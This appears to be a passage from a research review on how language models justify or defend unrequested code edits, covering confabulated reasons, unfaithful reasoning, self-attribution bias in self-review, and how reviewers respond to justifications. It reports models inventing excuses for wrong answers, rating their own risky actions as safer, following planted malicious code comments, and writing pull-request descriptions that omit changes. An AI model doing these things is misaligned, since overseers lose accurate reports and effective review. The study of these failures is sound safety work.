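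A model may also take ownership of work it would not normally have produced. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found that ten open models claimed on average 25.3% of such responses as intended. Recognition that the responses were unintended appeared only in models with at least 8 billion parameters, and above that size it rose steadily only in the Gemma family. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, report that some models claimed authorship of successful coding runs more often than of failed ones. If this carries over to over-editing, models may readily claim and defend a repair that passes its tests, including the extra code.

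Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered the internal state of several models and then asked them to repeat their request. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each misreported it in all eight cases. Because every model misreported it every time, the test could not have revealed an effect of size. When the prompt warned that something was wrong, the 7-billion-parameter model explained the mismatch in 29% of cases by inventing a story about the user, typically a correction the user never made. Ou counted these inventions only for that model.

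### Contradictory answers, each with its own argument

Models also produce arguments for conflicting answers without any tampering. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked factual questions in both directions, such as whether the Ajay River lies south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. Exactly one answer should be yes.

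Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs. In one of these runs, it reasoned correctly that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and that the salt flat is in Argentina. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense.

The reasoning in this experiment comes before the answer, but Arcuschin and colleagues call it post-hoc rationalization. They use the term because a model seems to favour yes or no on a whole type of question and then produce an argument for that answer. They collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of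 that type.

The table compares lighter and larger products from the same developer.

| Developer | Lighter model | Unfaithful pairs | Larger model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |

The smaller model's rate is at least 15 times the larger model's in every row. Among open models with known sizes, the rate also fell as size increased, though these models come from different developers. It was 4.50% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, 2.09% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion and 1.23% for DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion.

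The pattern has exceptions if "larger" means newer or stronger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84%, about four times that of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering, its rate fell to 0.04% with a budget of 1,024 tokens and to 0.25% with 64,000. Part of the difference between the budgets is that the model declined to answer more often with the smaller one. At least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer on 27.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% at the larger budget. Arcuschin and colleagues manually checked some cases and found that the extra reasoning sometimes led the model to make up grounds for a yes or a no where it had previously admitted lacking the information.

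Knowledge explains at least some of the gap between tiers. A pair can count as unfaithful only if the model gets one version wrong at least half the time. A model that usually gets both versions right on 97% of the pairs can't have an unfaithfulness rate above 3%, however it reasons. Larger models tend to know more about obscure rivers and films, so fewer of their pairs can count as unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the two Claude Sonnet models had similar accuracy but quite different rates, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. But the gap between Haiku and Sonnet is much larger, and this comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from knowledge.

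Alternatively, the order of the names may affect which facts a model recalls, in which case its argument could accurately reflect faulty recall. In the typical model, the facts changed but the type of argument didn't in 52% of the unfaithful pairs. In another 18%, only the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain. About 2% of the question pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, so small differences between the best models deserve little weight.

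A stronger model can contradict itself less often and still reason unsoundly. Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem is to find the whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single example for n = 2, found that it failed, and ruled out every n from 2 upward, citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that it had not written out. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

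Arcuschin and colleagues had the impression, from the examples they read, that Qwen 72B, a weaker model at these problems, mostly made plain errors, while Claude's unsound steps were subtler. This is one of the few direct hints that more capable models produce more convincing bad arguments, but they did not measure the difference.

### The invented bonus

GPT-5.1 produced a more inventive argument in tests reported in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026). In one problem, three siblings write 20, 40 and 60 stories in a week and twice as many the next week, for a total of 360. The prompt included a statement that the user had calculated 396. GPT-5.1 calculated 360, then reasoned that 396 was exactly 10% more and that the problem probably implied a 10% bonus for beating a weekly quota. It answered 396. In another problem, it explained a $3 difference between its total and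 the user's as a charge for shopping bags.

GPT-5.1 invented the bonus before giving its final answer, so this case also differs from explaining an answer afterward on request. But the wrong number was already in the prompt, and the model made up a reason that led to it. An agent explaining a finished edit might similarly defend an extra feature by citing a requirement that nobody stated.

Chang argues that such behavior shows inverse scaling on hard problems, because weak models lack the ability to connect a correct calculation to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the user's wrong number. The problems are grade-school word problems, and the hard set contains the 100 with the longest solutions. A dash means Chang gives no figure.

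| Problems and instructions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary problems, answer only | 68.0% | 44.0% | – |
| 500 ordinary problems, reason step by step | 87.0% | 54.5% | – |
| 500 ordinary problems, reason and trust your own verified result | – | – | 11.4% |
| 100 hard problems, reason and trust your own verified result | 0.0% | – | 8.0% |

The claim rests on the last row, where GPT-5.1 adopted the wrong number eight times and GPT-3.5 never did. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the models were equally prone to this error, but it is hard to interpret.

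On the ordinary problems, GPT-3.5, the weaker model, adopted the user's wrong number more often under both prompts that allow a comparison. It did so in 68% of cases even when it gave only a number and couldn't write a rationalization. Going along with the user evidently doesn't require the ability to construct a clever argument, so a lack of that ability can't easily explain why GPT-3.5 never went along with the user on the hard problems.

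The eight failures don't fit the explanation well either. In the common pattern Chang describes, the model finds the right answer, notes that the user's number is wrong, and then gives the user's number anyway. It contradicts itself openly and doesn't invent a reason. Chang doesn't count how often any of the models invented a reason, so the bonus and the bag charge show that GPT-5.1 can do so, but not that it does so more than weaker models.

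GPT-3.5's responses also included invented reasons. In one problem, Tom had eight marbles and gave away three. When the user claimed that six remained, the response suggested that Tom might have found one. This excuse is cruder than a quota bonus, but both justify a wrong number. The models are several generations apart and their sizes are not public, so even a clear trend could have come from changes in training.

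### Identifying what would change the answer

The study by Kalyvas and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that larger models explain themselves better. Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, the larger a model was, the more often its edits to a text changed its own classification of that text (correlation 0.87).

Larger models do not appear to have achieved this by rewriting more of the text. Size was only weakly related to how much of the original wording survived, and if anything the larger models kept slightly more of it. They also made more of their edits to passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct label, with a correlation of 0.78.

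General skill with text could explain part of the gain, so the gain doesn't prove self-knowledge. To show self-knowledge, a model would have to predict its own decisions better than an equally capable model could predict them, and Kalyvas and colleagues did not make that comparison.

They also found that a good-looking reason can be a worse guide to a model's behavior. In one version, the models first named the main evidence for their classification and then edited that evidence. The edits became smaller and closer to the human annotations, but they changed the classification less often. Keeping the original classification in the conversation gave the highest success rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. This broadly agrees with Wu's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was much harder to mislead about its choice when its earlier reasons were available.

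Both tasks had clear labels, and an unrequested edit has many possible causes, so the result may not carry over to code. An experimenter could test this by asking a model that added a check during a repair to change the repair request just enough that it would no longer add the check, and then running the new request in a fresh conversation. If the check disappeared, the model would have identified something that its edit depended on. Having models of similar ability do the same for one another's edits would help separate self-knowledge from general skill.

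### Better self-knowledge or better stories

Larger models probably do both better, but the evidence for the two is uneven. Kalyvas and colleagues and Arcuschin and colleagues used very different methods, and in both sets of tests larger models generally gave accounts that fitted their behavior better. General skill and knowledge could explain part of each result, but the results give little reason to think that larger models understand their own decisions less well.

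No comparable evidence shows that larger models invent reasons more often. The inverse scaling Chang reported depends on one pair of models and reverses on easier problems. It is more plausible that larger models invent more convincing reasons, since it takes some skill to notice a gap of exactly 10% and think of a bonus that would explain it. But only a handful of examples support this, and nobody seems to have measured how convincing invented reasons are across the sizes of one model family.

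A larger model might invent reasons less often, because it more often has a sound one, but the reasons it does invent might be more convincing. Which effect matters more for unrequested edits probably depends on how easily someone can check the reason.

In the paired questions, knowledge helps a model avoid errors because only one answer can be right. But there is nearly always a reasonable argument for an extra check or fallback. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements about the code, but it will also have more true reasons to offer when asked to defend the edit. Larger models' advantage on factual questions may therefore shrink for optional edits, while their skill at writing a good defense remains.

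## Models grading their own changes

Coding agents often review their own work before a person does. A programmer may ask an agent whether its patch is ready to merge, or a monitoring program may prompt a model to approve the step it has just taken. If the model grades its own work too generously, an unrequested change is more likely to pass this review.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's grade for a piece of work depends on where the work appears in the conversation. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

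### The same patch in three contexts

In the baseline format, a user presents a patch in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in the same response. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.

The study covered ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B from Google, and GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI. The paper also lists GPT-4o but leaves it out of its ranking of the models. The main tasks involved writing code and using a computer, for instance to handle email. Simpler tests used multiple-choice questions and stories about moral dilemmas.

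To test code correctness, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues that an older 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve, then rated the patches out of 10. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half.

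When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it put about 1 in 100 pairs of working and failing patches in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.89 in the same-turn format (about 11 pairs in 100) and 0.92 in the previous-turn format (about 8 in 100). Most of the drop came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones. A lack of skill can't explain the drop, since GPT-5 could tell the patches apart in a new conversation.

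The ratings may still be a rough guide to quality. A reader commenting on the online summary *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* pointed out that nearly all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

In the next test, on security, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that looked like instructions from the project's maintainers and invited unsafe changes, such as leaving a database open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comment. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. This is the closest the study comes to testing unrequested changes, because the user had asked only for a bug fix. However, the file contained a comment requesting the unsafe code.

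In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. An earlier draft of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports the average risk rating for 65 risky situations, such as clicking a phishing link. The average fell from 82 to 61 out of 100 after the experimenters made the model take the action.

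### What does and doesn't produce the bias

Telling a model that it wrote a patch has little effect on its rating of the patch. Khullar and colleagues presented the same insecure patches in new conversations and attributed them to the model, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across the three versions. The large shifts appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation.

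*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rated sets of ingredients from 1 to 7. All ten scored sets labeled "your own selection" higher than sets labeled "another language model" (about 4.9 versus 4.5 on average), whether or not the label was true.

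The two findings are similar in size relative to their rating scales. A gap of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point range. Stated authorship may well have a small effect in both studies, perhaps slightly larger for matters of taste than for code security. When selections were unlabeled, Chae and colleagues found no general preference for a model's own selections after accounting for their quality and the judges' strictness.

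Who actually wrote the patch matters much more. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format, even though the conversation made the patches look like Sonnet's own. This rules out the explanation that the formats alone raise scores. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own work in some way, but did not find out how.

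It also means that a common test, which checks a reviewing model on a fixed set of patches by other models or people, would miss the problem. A model could separate good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in that test, then do noticeably worse on patches it has just written. The bias can also extend to work the model didn't produce. The actions in the phishing scenarios were prewritten, but models still rated them as less risky when the conversation presented them as the model's own.

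Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias.

### Whether size predicts it

Khullar and colleagues rank the models by how much their ratings of essays on ethical questions shifted when the essays appeared as the models' own work. The table groups the results by model family, in points out of 10. According to the paper, a positive number means the model became more lenient, and a negative number means it became harsher.

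| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nano: −1.27 | mini: −0.15 | full: −0.65 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: +0.10 | – | 120B: −0.41 |
| Claude | 3.5 Haiku: +0.74 | Sonnet 4: −0.79 | Opus 4.1: −0.46 |

On this reading, the smallest model grades its own changes most leniently in the GPT-OSS and Claude families, but most harshly in the GPT-5 family. The Claude models also come from different generations, so only the GPT-5 and GPT-OSS rows compare models released together.

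The signs of these numbers may be reversed. Seven of the ten models have negative numbers, yet Khullar and colleagues write that models more often shifted in their own favor on these essays. Both could be true if the harsher shifts were fewer but larger. But if a negative number means a lower rating for harm, the most biased models would be Gemma 3 27B, at −2.42, and GPT-5 nano. That would fit a remark elsewhere in the paper that smaller and open models tended to shift more. Reversing the signs would also reverse the order within each family, so the trend with size in the GPT-5 family would still be the opposite of the trend in the other two.

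These essays are a weak test because the bias is usually strongest when models rate text they have just written, and these models were not doing that. Large models are much less uncertain when processing their own text than other models' text. If this helps them recognize their work, the bias could grow with size on their own patches without showing up in these essays. There is no good evidence yet that size predicts self-attribution bias in either direction.

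### Preferring an answer that is wrong

Size has a clearer effect when a model compares its own answer with another model's. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, judge their own answers against those of seven other models. The judges were not told which model wrote which answer. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and short Python tasks, so the experimenters could check which answers were right.

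Larger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. On programming tasks where exactly one of the two answers was right, when the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 49.1% of the time. For the 72-billion-parameter version, the figure was 85.1%.

The results differ when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. The table shows how often the Qwen2.5 models still preferred their own answers in those cases.

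| Qwen2.5 size | Mathematics | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| 14B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| 32B | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

Larger models made fewer mistakes but generally defended them more often. This is the strongest evidence in this section for inverse scaling, although it is weaker for code than for mathematics. In the Gemma 2 family, the rate for programming fell slightly, from 41.8% at 9 billion parameters to 39.6% at 27 billion. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, had rates of 67.6% and 44.1%, a larger gap than the one between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

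The figures for the largest models probably rest on few cases. A 72-billion-parameter model seldom fails on a problem that a much weaker model solves, and several of its rates against individual opponents are exactly 50% or 100%. Chen and colleagues give each opponent equal weight in the average, however few cases it contributes. The few problems a large model gets wrong may also be unusually misleading.

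A model that has misunderstood a problem may judge both answers by the same misunderstanding. It would then prefer its own wrong answer because it looks correct rather than because the model wrote it, much like the honest mistakes described at the start. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checks for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its votes for its own answer are not evidence of self-preference. According to Chae and colleagues, the study attributes almost 90% of previously measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing the answers.

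General leniency can also look like self-preference. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents scored 117 research papers that they had written. Kimi Code gave all three agents' papers higher scores than the other reviewers did, but it did not give its own papers the highest scores. Similarly, an agent that approves its own over-edited patch might also have approved the patch if another agent had written it.

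Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict made Qwen2.5 models less likely to prefer their own wrong answers in mathematics. The rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 71.0% to 56.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Khullar and colleagues found no such benefit, probably because the two studies measure different things. Working through a math problem can reveal an error in the answer, whereas the models in the self-attribution tests could often already identify what was wrong with a patch when it appeared in a new conversation. Reasoning may also help less with an unneeded input check, because the check doesn't produce a wrong result that reasoning could reveal.

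Models may grade their own over-edited patches especially generously because the patches are long. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, among 12 models grading answers against lists of criteria, self-preference increased with answer length on a programming test and a health test. Its explanation is that longer answers are harder to evaluate.

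The measure that Chen and colleagues used excludes pairs in which both answers are correct, which leaves out the comparison that matters most for over-editing. For example, if a model's 60-line repair and a one-line fix both pass the tests, the pair does not count. We therefore don't know whether larger models more often choose their own longer repair over a shorter one that works equally well.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

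A model may also fail to notice a mistake because nobody has asked it to look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message said that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own response began with that statement, and the model continued from there. Tsui calls the difference in how often models recover the *self-correction blind spot*:

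blind spot = 1 − (share recovered in the model's own response) / (share recovered in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer on 97.4% of grade-school math problems when the error was in the user's message, but on 65.5% when the error was in its own response. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was about 33% (1 − 65.5/97.4). The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

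On Tsui's three main sets of problems, the larger model had a smaller blind spot in both pairs of models that can be compared. The blind spot was 83 to 97% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32 to 69% for Llama 3.3 70B. It averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In both pairs, the larger model is also newer, so the difference may not be due to size.

The Llama result reversed on a task that involved tracking shuffled objects. The 8-billion-parameter model recovered from 24.6% of the errors in the user's message and 7.3% of those in its own response, while the 70-billion-parameter model recovered from 93.1% and 12.7%. The larger model did better in both positions, but it also left uncorrected far more errors in its own response that it could fix when they were in the user's message.

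Training again seems to matter more than size. Models trained to reason at length had almost no blind spot. Tsui also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot across models by 89.3%. But that word is also a hint that something is wrong, and Wu's experiments showed that models readily abandon a choice when a user suggests they should.

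The headline figure does not measure how often models miss their own mistakes in practice, because Tsui wrote the errors into the responses. When Tsui took errors that small models had made and put them in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Most of the errors they missed may have been beyond their ability to correct. An unneeded addition to working code isn't an error of this kind, so a model that corrects its arithmetic may still keep the addition.

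### Reviewing in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and the conversation that led to it into a new context before asking for a rating. Their baseline works much the same way. According to the online summary, models in that format rated their own patches barely more leniently than other models' patches.

A fresh session may find more mistakes, but this is less certain. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared reviews in a fresh session with reviews in the session that had produced the work. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. The fresh session scored higher than the original on code (40.7% against 37.0%) but slightly lower on presentation scripts (20.7% against 22.1%). A later reanalysis left it unclear whether a fresh session has a real advantage over a single review in the original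 session.

Reviewing a model's changes may not require a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a fresh session of the same model scored 40.7% on code, and a GPT model used as a second reviewer scored 37.2%. The GPT model found slightly more errors (40.0% against 36.7%), but a larger share of its reports were false alarms.

None of this directly shows whether models are lenient toward their own unrequested changes. Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings of correctness, risk or harm. A patch that fixes the bug but adds 60 unneeded lines could still deserve a high score for correctness. Their tasks were also short, and they did not test long sessions with many turns or agents that condense their history as they work.

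A fresh reviewer also needs to know what the user asked for. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) wrote a conversation between a developer and an agent for each of 47 software design documents, and planted nine defects in each document that conflicted with the conversation. In one example, they had agreed that a command should expire after 60 seconds, but the document said five minutes. Reviewers who saw only the document found 1 of the 423 conflicts, and those who also had the conversation found 416. The first figure is low by design, because Farrag had removed conflicts that a reader could spot from the document alone.

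Like the wrong expiry time, many unrequested changes can't be recognized from the finished patch alone. A reviewer who hasn't seen the request can judge whether a new file format works, but not whether the user wanted it.

Including the conversation did little harm in Farrag's experiment. Reviewers found 87.5% of the defects visible in the document itself with the conversation and 88.4% without it, even though the prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own. But the reviewers had not written the documents, and Khullar and colleagues found that the bias usually fades in that situation, so the result doesn't show that an agent can safely review a patch in the same session where it wrote the patch. Starting a new session and putting both the request and the patch in the user's message would avoid that risk and still let the reviewer check what the user wanted.

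## What a justification is worth at a review gate

Suppose a reviewer cannot tell from a patch whether an added check is needed, and the agent gives a good reason for it. The more often the agent would give an equally good reason for an unneeded check, the less weight the reviewer should give this one.

### A reason as evidence

The weight of the reason is a ratio of two probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

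weight = P(convincing reason | change needed) / P(convincing reason | change not needed)

The reviewer multiplies the ratio by the odds they would have given, before hearing the reason, that the change was needed. A ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, so the reason is no evidence either way.

In an example with invented numbers, a model makes 1,000 changes, of which 65% are needed. It gives a convincing reason for 98% of the needed changes and 90% of the unneeded ones, so the ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. The reviewer therefore sees convincing reasons for 637 needed changes and 315 unneeded ones. About 67% of these 952 changes are needed, so a convincing reason raises the reviewer's confidence that a change is needed by only about two percentage points.

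The lack of a convincing reason would be much stronger evidence. The model gives no convincing reason for 13 needed changes and 35 unneeded ones, so a change without one has only a 27% chance of being needed. But these changes make up just 48 of the 1,000 cases.

The audit by Goel and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on the ratio for real agents. When told to drop any code they could not justify, the models kept 64.5% of the unneeded code. If they had kept all the needed code, the ratio would have been 1/0.645, or 1.55, enough to raise 65% to about 74%. The actual ratio must have been lower, because about a third of the blocks they dropped were needed.

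When a model argues better, its reasons can be less informative to a reviewer. If a weaker model found convincing reasons for 90% of needed changes and only 45% of unneeded ones (these figures are also invented), its ratio would be 2, and a convincing reason would raise the reviewer's confidence from 65% to 79%. A convincing reason from the stronger model in the first example would raise it less.

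The number of unneeded changes that pass review depends on how often the model makes them, how often it defends them instead of withdrawing them, and how often reviewers accept the ones it defends. The table multiplies these three rates for two models, using invented values.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an unneeded change | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Defends it | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Reviewer accepts the defended change | 0.50 | 0.70 |
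| Unneeded change gets in | 0.15 | 0.196 |

The large model makes 30% fewer unneeded changes than the small model but gets about 31% more through review. This result depends heavily on how often reviewers accept the changes each model defends. If they accepted half from both models, the large model would get 14 through in every 100 tasks, one fewer than the small model. The two would be equal if reviewers accepted about 54% of the large model's defended changes and half of the small model's.

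The higher defense rate is plausible, since larger Qwen2.5 models more often preferred their own wrong answers in tests by Chen and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers accept unneeded changes from models of different sizes. The available evidence covers how reviewers respond to reasons in general.

### How model reviewers respond

Model reviewers let many bad patches through even when nobody argues for them. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Anthropic models review 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a check of every label showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the bug report and the code and run their own tests, but they did not see any messages from the agent that wrote the patch.

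At the highest of three effort settings, Haiku 5.5 accepted 51% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 5.5 accepted 49% and Opus 5.5 accepted 45%. At the lowest setting, they accepted 78%, 65% and 67%, respectively. Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted 91% of the correct patches and 59% of the wrong ones. Their approval was therefore weak evidence that a patch was correct, since they were only about 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct patch as a wrong one. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the "wrong" label is debatable because the bug report may not require what the failing test checks.

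A working patch with an unneeded addition would probably pass this gate. Reviewers were instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to raise complexity in comments instead. Shen and colleagues plan a later study that varies a note from the patch's author, which could show directly what a justification adds.

For now, the clearest estimate comes from questions about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They then presented the same answers with a short justification. The table shows how often the models rejected the answers, with results for two families that come in three sizes.

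| Reviewer | Wrong answers, no reason | Wrong answers, with reason | Right answers, no reason | Right answers, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 66.7% | 27.1% | 60.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 20.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 43.8% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.4% | 38.5% | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.9% | 21.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.6% | 30.2% | 33.3% | 17.9% |
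| Average of all 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 23.3% | 12.6% |

On average, the reasons made the models more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but did not clearly change their ability to tell them apart. An approval therefore became slightly weaker evidence that the answer was right (the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.24), and a rejection became stronger evidence that it was wrong.

In all three model families, the largest model lost the least ability to reject wrong answers, though one family, InternVL3.5, had only two sizes. The loss did not shrink steadily with size, since the middle Gemma model lost more than the smallest one. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected right and wrong answers almost equally often, so its verdicts were of little use with or without a reason.

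More persuasive writing had no extra effect. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points on average, about the same as the 12.7 points for plain justifications. The drop was also nearly the same (12.4 points) when a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the justifications.

These results count against the idea that reviewers accept more from a larger model because it argues better. However, both models that wrote the reasons were fairly capable commercial ones, and Cai and colleagues did not test a very small one. Generic text with no specific support for the answer made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning borrowed from another question made them much stricter. A model may therefore need enough skill to write a specific, relevant reason, but gain little from further skill.

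In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied the reasons models gave for breaking their instructions. They trained Llama 3 8B to prefer one kind of answer, such as an immediate reward over a larger delayed one. They then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, the model more often ignored the principles and reinterpreted them to fit its choice. In one case, it rejected the option with the greater long-term benefit, reasoning that it might not need the benefit in a year.

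An untrained copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model then judged whether each answer followed the principles. Howe and Carroll counted how often this judge caught a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. The count rose during training in all five settings. A more capable judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

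A larger reviewer may be better at resisting bad reasons, which matters because developers often use small models as monitors to save money. But the stronger judge could also reason before giving its verdict, so size may not explain the whole difference. The count also leaves out any cases where the reasoning helped the judge catch a violation.

A strong judge can still go wrong when it can read the agents' thinking, as GPT-5.4 did in FixedBench. Gloaguen and colleagues give no figures for this, and the judge was labeling behavior rather than approving patches. Still, a review gate could withhold the thinking too, since a reviewer can look at the commands an agent ran and their output without reading the agent's account of them.

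### How human reviewers respond

People also tend to accept more when they see a reason. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation but no sources, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than without the explanation.

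In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 people each review nine small pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code project. For each one, participants saw GPT-4o's recommendation to accept or reject it. They followed the recommendation 66.7% of the time when it came without reasons and 89.2% of the time when it came with them. When the screen also tied each reason to particular lines of code, they followed it 77.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates.

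GPT-4o's recommendation always matched what the project had actually decided, so the experiment could not show whether reasons lead people to follow bad advice. The reasons also came from a reviewer rather than the author of the change. Still, every comment that disputed the AI's reasoning or expressed uncertainty about it came from participants who had the line-by-line explanations. One of them noticed that the argument contradicted the recommendation. At a review gate, a detailed explanation may therefore give the reviewer something to check, while a short one may only reassure them.

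Developers say they give an agent's explanation little weight. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases, 23.8% chose tests of the risky behavior, and 8.8% chose an explanation or description. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

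People may not act in line with the trust they report. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants reported the most trust in the version with the most detail, but followed the version with short reasons most often. A survey therefore can't show that developers are unaffected by a good reason.

An over-edited patch could also get through because it is hard to review. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labeling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

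### Descriptions that do not match the change

A justification doesn't help a reviewer if it leaves out the change in question. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna et al., 2026) compared the descriptions and code of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. Its automatic score flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched. In a hand-labeled sample, the score missed 45% of the clear mismatches, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

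Of 432 pull requests with partial or clear mismatches between description and code, 45.4% had descriptions that claimed changes the code did not contain. Another 22.0% had descriptions that left out significant changes. Such omissions were the most common problem when the task was to restructure existing code (40.5%). Omissions are the bigger concern for unrequested changes, because a reviewer who relies on the description may never learn of them.

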